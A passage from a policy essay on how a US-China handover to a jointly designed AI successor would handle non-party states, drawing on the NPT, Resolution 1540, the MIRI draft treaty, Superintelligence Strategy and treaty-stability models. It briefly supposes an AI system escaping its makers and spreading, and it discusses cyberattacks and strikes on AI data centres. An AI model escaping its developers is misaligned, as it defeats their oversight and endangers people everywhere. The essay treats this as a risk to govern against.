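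Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), those nine had 12,241 warheads in January 2025. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea together had about 4% of the warheads.

The nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain much less well, and the other members resent it. The members review the treaty about every five years and must approve any final document unanimously. They last did so in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The latest review, in New York in May 2026, failed to produce a final document. Jiji Press attributed this to differences over disarmament, while Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blamed a deadlock over Iran.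 Negotiators had already removed a call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on replacing New START. The treaty is still in force, but Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) reports that the same divisions remained six months later.

### What kept other countries from building the bomb

It is hard to tell how much of this restraint the treaty caused. Countries that had no plans to build a bomb gave up little by signing, while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out because they wanted to keep the option. Simply comparing members with non-members therefore exaggerates the treaty's effect. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how willing each country was to join such treaties. They still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, but no statistical method can fully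 measure a government's private intentions.

American alliances seem to have mattered more than the treaty for the countries most able to build a bomb. West Germany and Japan had the industry to do so, and both relied on American protection. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops, and continued it after ratifying the NPT in 1975. It gave up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant in January 1976 because Washington threatened to end the alliance. Taiwan was also an NPT member when American officials made it shut down suspicious work in 1977 and again in 1988.

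Cost and domestic politics explain other cases. Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, had studied building a bomb for years but decided during the 1960s that the money was better spent on conventional forces. Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry after their military governments fell, and began inspecting each other in 1991, before either had joined the NPT.

The treaty probably mattered most by making these decisions visible and harder to reverse. West Germany could see that Italy and Sweden had accepted the same inspections, and inspectors discovered North Korea's false declaration because the country had agreed to let them in. Without American protection, though, the treaty would probably not have satisfied South Korea or West Germany.

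Britain or South Korea might ask what would replace their alliance with the United States if Washington handed its AI systems over to a successor that China had helped to design. A written promise would probably not be enough. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the NPT in 1994, after the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

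### The Khan network

The NPT binds governments, and for decades few people worried that private businesses could spread the bomb. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a company that supplied Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German uranium-enrichment firm. He returned to Pakistan with designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and a list of companies that sold the parts. His laboratory produced the uranium for Pakistan's bomb.

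From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold this technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They used a trading company in Dubai, a factory in Malaysia, and engineers and workshops in Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa. All five host countries were NPT members by the time the Libyan deal was under way, but some had weak export laws, and the parts often looked like ordinary industrial goods.

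In October 2003 American and European officials diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya renounced its weapons programme and handed over documents that included a bomb design. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's permission. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Many researchers doubt that Khan could have sent so much equipment abroad without help from the army.

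Khan's network resembles what could happen if staff left an AI company and took its methods with them. Centrifuge designs were as easy to copy as model weights. But Khan's customers still had to obtain thousands of precise parts and install them, which gave foreign intelligence agencies years to notice. Libya, one of those customers, never got a working enrichment plant. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has a finished product and needs only hardware that many companies rent out.

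### Resolution 1540

The Security Council responded by unanimously adopting Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. The resolution requires all states to pass and enforce laws against any non-state actor who tries to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. States must also account for related materials, guard them and control their export. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it issue binding orders to deal with threats to peace. The resolution therefore bound all states without ratification, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never accepted the NPT.

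Governments had already consented in one sense, since every UN member agrees in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Some still objected that fifteen countries were writing laws for the whole world. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, voted in favour after the sponsors made clear that the resolution would not touch its own weapons. To win over China, the sponsors dropped language about intercepting ships. The resolution sets no penalty for countries that do not comply, and its committee mostly collects reports and arranges help. Malaysia passed a comprehensive export control law only in 2010.

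The United States and China could try the same approach for AI. As permanent members of the Security Council, they could propose a resolution requiring every state to license large training runs, guard the weights of powerful models and prosecute anyone who trained above a set limit without permission. The resolution would apply to developers in countries that had refused to sign the handover, and it could be in force within weeks. The Trump administration would first have to drop its opposition to binding global rules.

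France, Britain and Russia could each veto such a resolution. France would have the strongest commercial reason to veto it, because it is home to Mistral, and Russia might demand a share in the joint successor. Britain and France last used their vetoes in 1989, so they might prefer to bargain over the text. The United States and China would also need seven other votes, since a resolution requires nine of the Council's fifteen. India, Japan and the UAE have no veto, but they could help deny the resolution those votes when they hold elected seats.

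Even without a veto, a resolution modeled on Resolution 1540 would leave a large gap. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or body that acts without a state's lawful authority, so Mistral would fall outside the definition if the French government licensed its training runs. To stop a government that wanted its companies to continue, the Council would have to order that country to halt, as it did with North Korea in 2006. North Korea then held five more nuclear tests. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea, so enforcement also depends on the great powers continuing to agree.

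### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The regime could work with modest inspections because bomb material is scarce and easy to trace. After China's test, CIA director John McCone told colleagues that the first American and French bombs had each used about 6 kg of plutonium or more. The amount needed for a simple bomb has changed little since then, but the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls severalfold every year.

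A nuclear test also leaves evidence that other countries can detect. American aircraft collected debris from the Chinese explosion on more than thirty flights, and within four days US officials knew the bomb contained uranium. An AI training run leaves no comparable evidence outside the data centre, and a company can keep the finished model secret for months.

The negotiators of 1968 also had more time than an AI handover would probably allow. About two and a half years passed between the identical drafts and the treaty's entry into force. During those years, a country that wanted the bomb still had to build reactors or enrichment plants, whereas Mistral trained its Large 4 model in about two months.

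The NPT has survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons, partly because their arsenals are small and the five recognised powers kept most of the world's warheads. North Korea's fifty or so warheads have made South Korea more dependent on American protection, but they have not changed the balance between Washington and Moscow. The treaty has not yet been tested under the disarmament that Article VI promises. If the five recognised powers scrapped all their warheads today, India would have the largest arsenal in the world.

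## Draft AI agreements and their rules for non-parties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its members no procedure for stopping a country that stayed out and built a bomb. People drafting agreements on advanced AI have tried to supply one. An early attempt, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computing, drawing on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The fullest text is the MIRI draft of November 2025 by Scher and colleagues, which has fifteen articles and a commentary. MIRI's *Summary* condensed it in May 2026.

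The MIRI agreement would halt AI development, possibly for decades, on the premise that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Article I bans artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A joint successor strong enough to police the two powers would come close to that definition, so the text could not serve as a handover treaty. Its rules for outsiders are still relevant because a handover would need similar ones.

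### A council of two

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and would at first be its only members. The council acts only when both agree, and either can veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections and updates the technical limits. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Other countries can join, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. They cannot block an amendment, which takes effect as soon as the two council members agree on it.

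*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, gave other countries far more say. Its council had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries, and made most decisions by majority. Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council is quicker and better reflects the distribution of power in AI. They expect that other states with leverage may negotiate seats.

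Since Beijing would be unlikely to accept Taiwan as a party, the paper suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. International inspectors already visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States.

### Thresholds for training and for chips

Parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Developers could still adapt existing models, using up to 10²³ FLOP. Runs below 10²² FLOP would face no oversight.

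The upper limit is low by present standards. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, and GPT-4 used about 21 times the limit in 2023. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can predict the scale at which training becomes dangerous.

The limit on hardware follows from the limits on training. Each party would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored site. Even with faster, low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s at half speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A group small enough to escape monitoring therefore could not complete a banned run quickly. Chips in different buildings would count as one group if a fast connection joined them or if they worked on the same task. Because the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, the parties would also ban research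 into cheaper training methods, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips.

### What happens to countries that stay out

Under Article I, each party must assist other parties' "reasonable measures" to stop superintelligence in non-party states, or at least not impede them. A party would not have to join sanctions or an attack, but it could not shelter the target. The text defines neither "reasonable" nor "impede", so a government that closed its airspace to American bombers could plausibly claim that it had only declined to help.

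Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. They would also need the Technical Body's permission to sell non-parties ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, including those in phones and laptops. A country that stayed out could therefore lose access to much of its modern electronics as well as its AI hardware. It could still rent AI chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor how it used them, though the paper mentions a ban on renting as a further step.

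Article VIII forbids parties to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere. In a post on non-parties published the same month, MIRI added that researchers who move abroad to continue such work should risk arrest. MIRI also proposed paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for other countries to hire.

MIRI's post describes problems that a country outside the agreement can cause without building superintelligence. Parties must pay to monitor it, which is hardest for small members with little intelligence capacity. Parties may also secretly move their own AI projects there. The country's companies can undercut competitors that bear the costs of monitoring, and those competitors will then press their governments to stay out too. MIRI's main remedy is to make membership worth having. Members could keep their AI chips under supervision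 and use the coalition's computing for approved purposes, and rich members would help poor ones with the costs. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services.

If inducements fail, Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against any state, party or not, when there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or is about to. Parties would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or use military force to disable or destroy them. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the project has stopped. It may not annex territory or overthrow the government. Other parties promise not to retaliate. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the arrangement as a defensive military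 coalition and compares it to former enemies uniting against an urgent common threat.

### How long a two-country halt would last

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a joint halt without global enforcement would last a couple of years, until the next developer caught up. They cite one web page for these estimates, a comparison of AI trends by country from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and show no calculation.

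Such a comparison measures how far behind the outsiders are now, but the length of the halt also depends on how fast they move afterwards. If the two powers stop completely, an outsider that trails by six to twelve months, as Mistral probably does, catches up in that time. If a chip embargo slows it as much as it would slow the UAE, it catches up in 9 to 22 months. The estimate of a couple of years is therefore reasonable for an outsider that starts a year behind and cannot buy chips, but too long for most others.

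The authors note that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the present frontier to superintelligence, so an outsider that caught up might still be far from superintelligence. That is less reassuring in a handover, because an outsider that matched the last national systems could lead Washington or Beijing to keep one of its own.

MIRI concedes that a single reckless project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint, but argues that partial membership can work if the coalition controls the chip supply and includes the countries with very large numbers of chips. This argument relies partly on the belief that an outsider with few chips would need many years of research to make up for the shortage. "Many years" looks optimistic given the same team's estimate of 60-fold yearly catch-up gains, even if that estimate overstates the pace during a halt.

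### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). According to Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival alone builds superintelligence. Those powers would therefore stop the rival with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. In the resulting stand-off, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power holds back because it expects the others to wreck its project. No country has to sign anything, so it makes no difference who is a party.

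This kind of deterrence works only if governments know roughly what would provoke an attack and believe that it would come. AI development has no event as clear as a missile launch, and a government could mistake an ordinary fault in a data centre for sabotage. In April 2025, MIRI published a critique identifying changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

The theory also applies to a handover itself. Russia or India might fear a superintelligence shared by the United States and China as much as one owned by either, and *Superintelligence Strategy* implies that they would try to sabotage it. The months of the swap would be a good time to do so, since engineers would be refitting data centres on both sides.

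### A treaty among middle powers

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal, assumes that neither superpower cooperates at first. It describes a bad choice for middle powers, the "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins the race. It proposes that they instead restrain both superpowers by adopting a verification system, such as the one in Articles IV to IX of the MIRI agreement, and pressuring everyone else to accept it.

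Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one, rising from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. All members would act at the same time, which makes the response predictable and spreads any retaliation among them.

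The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world output and 20% of world population. On rough 2025 figures, the European Union and India alone would just pass both tests, with about 21% of output and 23% of population. The population test is much harder to pass without India or China. The European Union, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Japan together have about 1.56 billion people, slightly fewer than the 1.64 billion required, so India would have something close to a veto.

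The hope is that membership would grow until one superpower joined to isolate the other, but the paper acknowledges that this depends on timing. A government that believes it is about to win permanently will accept enormous temporary losses, and sanctions may no longer change its behavior.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks the US government would never let another country dictate its AI policy. He attributes the proposal to two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, and praises its honesty about what success would take, which he says includes threats to sabotage a former ally's digital infrastructure. Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit supports Leicht's view of Washington. The United States could also deal with members one at a time, offering chips to one and threatening another with tariffs. Heavy penalties for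 leaving might hold the group together, but they would make governments slower to join.

### An outsider with 100,000 chips

The three approaches are easiest to compare in a single case. Suppose a wealthy country that has signed none of the agreements owns 100,000 lawfully bought H100s. It announces that it will train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4 took. If the chips run at half their peak speed, the training will take about eight weeks.

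| What the country does | MIRI agreement | Threats of sabotage | Middle-power treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the chips but trains nothing large | Parties stop selling it chips and equipment | Rival powers watch it | Members restrict trade in AI goods and services |
| Starts the run | Sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans, appeal to the Security Council | Possible cyberattack by any power that feels threatened | Penalties rise with each red line it crosses |
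| Carries on | Cyberattack, seizure or military strike by any party | Possible strike on its data centres or power supply | Economic isolation, and force in extreme cases |
| Gives in | It can join and keep its chips under monitoring | No agreed terms | It can join the verification system |

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres a tenth the size of this country's, so the parties to the MIRI agreement would have little trouble finding it. The agreement lets them monitor it by satellite and other remote means and encourages them to help one another do so. They cannot demand entry, because short-notice inspections depend on the host's duty to open the site within 24 hours, and a non-party has no such duty.

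The run passes 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. Under a clause in Article II, any development that exceeds the limits without the Technical Body's approval "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. The parties then have grounds to act under Article XII, although the country has broken no promise and may only want a better chatbot. The same clause would apply to Mistral if it trained another model like Large 4, which by a rough estimate used 26 times the limit.

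The embargo would not affect this run, because the country already has the chips. Sanctions would have eight weeks to work, and they rarely change a government's policy that fast. Article XII lets parties skip them in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Nearly every large training run would qualify, so the parties might go from a warning to a cyberattack within days.

Any party could attack without asking the council first. The council would review the attack afterwards and could penalise the party if the attack was unnecessary or disproportionate. But the council decides by consensus, and the draft does not bar a member from judging its own case, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

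The outcome is less certain under *Superintelligence Strategy*. A hundred thousand H100s are well under 1% of the world's AI computing power, so Washington and Beijing might not feel threatened enough to act. If the country were an American ally, Beijing might feel threatened while Washington did not. Beijing would then have to choose between attacking its partner's ally and keeping more of its own AI systems in reserve.

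The middle-power treaty's effect on the country would depend on which states had joined. The country would struggle to replace its chips if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea were members, but could otherwise keep buying them. It could also join the coalition, where it would have more influence than in a group run by Washington and Beijing. In a handover, the coalition would probably direct its penalties at those two powers, because their joint successor would cross the coalition's red lines long before this country's model did.

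### Whether force against a non-party would be legal

Refusing to trade with a country is mostly lawful, though specific trade treaties can forbid it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. The United Nations Charter, however, prohibits military force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself under Article 51, which preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs".

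Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, arguing that superintelligence built anywhere threatens every state and could arrive so fast that defence must come before the attack. Many governments accept the use of force against an imminent attack. The traditional test dates from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires the need for self-defence to be instant and overwhelming and to leave no time for deliberation. Openly training a model for eight weeks does not meet this test, because it is not an attack and it gives other states time to deliberate.

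The paper also cites as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in about 2010, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases are good evidence that powerful states attack programmes they fear and often escape punishment, but weak evidence that the attacks were legal. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council condemned it unanimously, with the United States voting in favour.

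An agreement between Washington and Beijing could not give them a right to bomb a non-party such as Brazil, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's duties under the Charter override its duties under any other treaty. The promise in Article XII not to retaliate would bind only the parties. The middle-power proposal has the same weakness, since its members would simply declare that the most dangerous AI research amounts to an armed attack. The proposal acknowledges that this departs from established custom, and justifies it by arguing that the winner of an AI race could gain a permanent advantage, whereas nuclear rivals can deter one another indefinitely.

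The Security Council could still authorise force, subject to its members' vetoes, but the MIRI draft does not require the parties to wait for the Council's decision.

### Nuclear states, misuse and resentment

The MIRI draft has no separate rule for non-parties with nuclear weapons, which India might be. Scher and colleagues expect to avoid the problem by bargaining, since they accept that the permanent members of the Security Council and other strong states will join only if the agreement suits them. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued more bluntly in Time magazine in 2023 that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

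Whether a strike on an unauthorised run is sensible depends on how likely the run is to produce superintelligence. Suppose the chance is 1%, and superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, a figure the authors use when arguing with sceptics. The run then carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction, and a strike with a one-in-fifty chance of starting a nuclear war looks like the greater danger. If the run had a 50% chance of producing superintelligence, the extinction risk would be one in twenty, and the strike would be much easier to defend. Article II does not account for this difference, because it presumes that every large unauthorised run is an attempt at superintelligence.

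The paper acknowledges that a government could abuse a system that centralises AI hardware, monitors training and tracks researchers. It argues that the present course is worse, since it could leave superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people, and it suggests narrow powers, transparency and multilateral controls as safeguards. This is a reasonable defence of a halt, under which nobody has superintelligence, but a poor defence of a handover, in which two governments would hold both the enforcement powers and the most capable system.

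A government could use the agreement to cripple a foreign competitor. Article XII forbids attacks for that purpose, but the council that judges an attack's purpose consists of the two countries most likely to attack.

Scher and colleagues expect reluctant countries to join for security, trade and access to chips. They say less about what a joining country would give up. The United States and China could change the rules without its consent. To leave, it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. A government with 100,000 chips might prefer an embargo. The earlier draft's 15-seat council would be easier to accept and closer to the international body that 20 countries asked for in September 2026.

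### What a handover could borrow

Much of the draft agreement would carry over to a handover with little change, including the two-member council, the chip registers, the export controls and the duty not to impede. Its timetable for finding chips would nearly fit. The draft calls for monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest clusters would take up to two years, longer than the swap in *AI 2027*, but that scenario requires only a supermajority of chips on each side.

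The rule on leaving would need to be stricter, because either power could race ahead during a 12-month notice period. Scher and colleagues mention several stronger options that they left out of their draft. Each power could hold a switch that permanently disabled the other's clusters, or new chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their approval. The parties could also move important hardware to third countries, which could confiscate it if either power withdrew. Holding the hardware would give those countries a stake in the agreement and leverage over both powers.

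The bans on training and research could not carry over to a handover, since the two powers would need to do both to build a successor. The Technical Body can approve runs above the limit for activities that it considers safe, and the council could use that power for the successor. But while a halt would hold both France and the United States to 10²⁴ FLOP, a handover would hold France to that limit while the two powers trained a system with perhaps 500 times as much computing, if the successor needed only as much as Grok 4. The two powers would also find it hard to justify bombing a data centre as self-defence against superintelligence while building a superintelligence themselves.

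Scher and colleagues allow the halt to end. Their possible conditions include years of proven success in making AI systems safe, and a development project that proceeds cautiously under global monitoring. A joint successor could meet the monitoring condition only if countries other than its two makers could inspect it.

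## Whether a joint successor must be global to be stable

A joint successor run by Washington and Beijing would cover about 21% of the world's people and 82% of its AI computing power. Whether it must be global to be stable depends on what "global" means. Global membership means that every state has joined the agreement behind the successor. Global reach means that the successor can detect and stop a dangerous AI project in any country. Global acceptance means that every state recognises the successor's authority.

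An arrangement can have universal membership, full compliance, binding force or perceived fairness without having the others. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, yet companies in China used a banned chemical for years before anyone traced it. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction binds states that never voted for it. Taiwan follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party, while many countries that did join resent how little the nuclear powers have disarmed.

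A handover is stable if neither power has good reason to go back to a national system and no outsider can force either one to. An outsider could destabilize the handover during the swap by catching up with the systems the two powers are retiring, or years later by building something the successor fails to stop.

### How fast an outsider catches up

Suppose the two powers freeze their national systems on signing day, when an outsider is *L* months behind. Here *s* is the outsider's speed as a fraction of the frontier's pace before the handover. The outsider reaches the level of the frozen systems after *L* ÷ *s* months. The handover is exposed if that happens before the successor is stronger than those systems and running in their place.

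| Outsider's lag (*L*) | Outsider's speed (*s*) | Time to catch up | Handover of 12 months | Handover of 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.5 | 8 months | Exposed | Exposed |
| 8 months | 0.5 | 16 months | Safe | Exposed |
| 24 months | 0.25 | 96 months | Safe | Safe |

The shortest common estimate of how far open-weight models trail is four months, and Scher and colleagues expected a gap of about 24 months between the two powers and the next developer. With a four-month gap, the outsider catches up four months before a one-year handover ends. With a 24-month gap, it is still five years from catching up when a three-year handover ends. The middle row uses the longer estimate of the open-weight lag, and it shows that whether the outsider catches up during a one-year handover can depend on how the gap is measured.

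A handover of *T* months is safe when *L* is greater than *s* × *T*. The two powers can influence *L* and *s* through export controls, but they have more control over *T*. If an outsider moves at half speed, shortening the handover by a year helps as much as adding six months to the lead.

The model treats the outsider's speed as constant, but a government that felt excluded might spend far more on AI, and an AI system good enough to do research could speed up its own development. An embargo or the loss of leading models to copy would slow the outsider down. The model also leaves out theft of a retired system's weights, which would make *L* zero and *s* irrelevant. If there are several outsiders, the fastest one determines the date.

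An outsider that matched the retired systems might still be unable to defeat the successor. An outsider with 2% of the world's chips could run only a few copies of its model, and the successor might be well ahead of the old systems from the start. But Chinese and American planners could not observe *L* and *s* directly, so they would probably plan for the worst plausible values and keep national systems in reserve even when the true values were safe.

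The model also ends when the handover is complete, but the computing needed for training keeps falling after that. If it falls to a third each year, a run that takes 100,000 H100 chips today would take about 3,700 after three years and 410 after five. A successor that had to monitor a few dozen large data centres abroad in its first year might have to monitor many thousands of small ones within a decade.

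### One uncontrolled country

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument that control has to reach everywhere. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as at least the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

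In Bostrom's default condition, states cannot reliably stop every small group inside their borders, and no dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Some people are also willing to cause mass destruction even if they suffer greatly for it. Bostrom imagines that nuclear bombs could be made with only glass, metal and a battery. Keeping the method secret would fail because other scientists would discover it, and the threat of punishment would not deter people who do not care about being caught.

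A single permissive state would then endanger everyone. His example is a biological weapon that one person could use to kill billions. A country that didn't monitor its citizens closely enough, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would be like a failed state that shelters pirates, but far more dangerous. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause such destruction. One in a million would be about 8,200 people, about 6,500 of them outside the United States and China.

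Partial coverage helps very little in a world where individuals or small groups could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause one might cut the risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows whether it would take thousands of them or just one. By the same reasoning, stopping all such people in the United States and China would cut the risk by about 2–3%. That estimate is too low for AI, because most of the hardware is in those two countries.

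Whether the argument applies to AI depends on whether one uncontrolled system could do damage on this scale. MIRI's researchers believe that any superintelligence built with present methods would do such damage wherever it was built. Bostrom mentions AI in a different part of his paper, as one of several technologies that might tempt great powers to strike first, and notes that the dangerous actors could be just two superpowers. A bilateral handover could deal with that danger without any other party signing.

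Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. He says his analysis leaves out most of the arguments against surveillance and global governance. His most extreme remedy, a monitoring device around every person's neck, would cost under 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 a person each year. Monitoring data centres would be much less intrusive, as long as dangerous training still needed them.

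Even if the hypothesis is true, it only supports giving a joint successor worldwide reach, which doesn't require every state to join. Bostrom writes that, in theory, one superpower would be enough if it were dominant enough to impose safeguards on everyone else in an emergency. He also warns that by the time the last country agreed to join, an earlier one might have changed its mind. Two powers that waited for every state before starting a handover could therefore wait for decades.

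### A coalition strong enough to hold

The main argument for starting with a few states comes from an earlier essay, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005). It defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A world government would be a singleton, and so would a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. The machine might be almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few conditions, such as a ban on war.

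A singleton can form without other states joining. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies that mattered to its security. A joint successor would begin with the combined lead of two powers. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands cooperated, they and the two powers could control most of the supply of new AI chips. Once the swap was complete, the successor would have about 41 times as much computing power as a third state that held 2% of the world total. With that margin, it could tolerate outsiders, much as high arms-control ceilings once let Moscow tolerate British and French missiles, although here the large force would belong to the successor rather than to either power.

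The successor would lack that margin during the swap. At the halfway point it would run 41% of the world's AI computing power, while the United States would still have 36% under national control and China 5%. All other countries together would have 18%, almost half as much as the successor. A coalition strong enough at the end of the handover may be too weak partway through, which is another reason to keep the handover short.

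The two arguments differ on how much harm a weak outsider can do. If the danger is that one AI power conquers another, a 41-to-1 advantage in computing is good protection. If one system can design a plague, or escape its makers and spread, the ratio matters much less, because the successor has to prevent every attempt. The answer may differ by threat. A successor with far more computing power could probably repair software faster than an outsider could attack it, but it could not vaccinate several billion people in a week.

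A global successor would carry its own risk because, as Bostrom points out, if a singleton turns bad, a whole civilisation turns bad with it. A badly governed state today may lose people to other countries, fall behind its competitors or copy a neighbour that does better, but under a singleton there would be no other states to move to, compete with or copy. Keeping a few independent AI powers could provide some insurance, but any that were strong enough to correct a bad successor would also be strong enough to destabilise a good one. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within itself.

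### Why two countries can agree when many cannot

The economist Scott Barrett has studied self-enforcing treaties, which can survive without a world government to enforce them. In models of such treaties, a coalition is stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies this test to disease control.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, models *N* identical countries that repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, for example by cutting pollution. If *z* countries cooperate, each country that defects gets a payoff of *b* × *z*, and each one that cooperates gets *d* × *z* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of cooperating and *d* is at least as large as *b*. Every country does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all are better off if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.

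The members can deter defection by threatening to stop cooperating, but only if they would actually carry out the threat. Under the best strategy that Barrett finds, a country that cheated must make amends by cooperating alone for a turn, which gives each of the others *b*. If they forgave it at once, they would each get *d* × *N* − *c*. They will punish it only if *b* is at least as large, so *N* can be at most (*b* + *c*) ÷ *d*. Each country loses more by punishing a cheat as the group grows, so a large group will forgive the cheat and the threat fails.

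In this model, two countries can always cooperate fully, but three may be too many. If *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4, for example, a stable treaty can have at most two members. With five countries, full cooperation would give each country 11. Under the stable treaty, the two members get 2 each and the three outsiders get 6 each. An outsider that joined would get only 5. If a member left, the treaty would collapse and everyone would get nothing.

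A bilateral handover looks rather like this example. The United States and China would bear the cost, while other countries would enjoy a safer world and keep their own AI programmes. In the model, large coalitions are possible only when the gains from cooperating are small. With *b* = *d* = 1 and *c* = 149, the treaty can hold 150 countries, and each gains 1 after paying a cost of 149. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that Barrett's result for a large number of countries still holds with two agreements instead of one. A treaty among middle powers alongside the handover might therefore not solve the problem.

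The model assumes that each country's cooperation adds a little to everyone's benefit, as a cut in pollution does. If one uncontrolled AI system could instead cancel everyone's gains, a country would have much less reason to free-ride, provided it knew that its own defection would ruin the arrangement for everyone, itself included. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar change in climate policy, in which each nation prefers to do its part if most others commit to theirs.

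Governments have more reason to want that kind of cooperation, but they find it harder to trust that everyone will keep to it. If 20 countries each have an independent 95% chance of keeping their promise, the chance that all of them do is only 36%. Governments that doubt the danger would also still think they are in the ordinary game, in which they benefit from staying out.

*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds that a small coalition can grow large if its members cooperate only partly. It also finds a trade-off between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones. A bilateral handover is about as narrow and deep as an agreement can be. On this model, two powers could begin alone, but they would probably have to ask less of later members than of themselves. For example,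 they might ask a country to accept inspections without dismantling its national AI.

### How the Montreal Protocol reached every country

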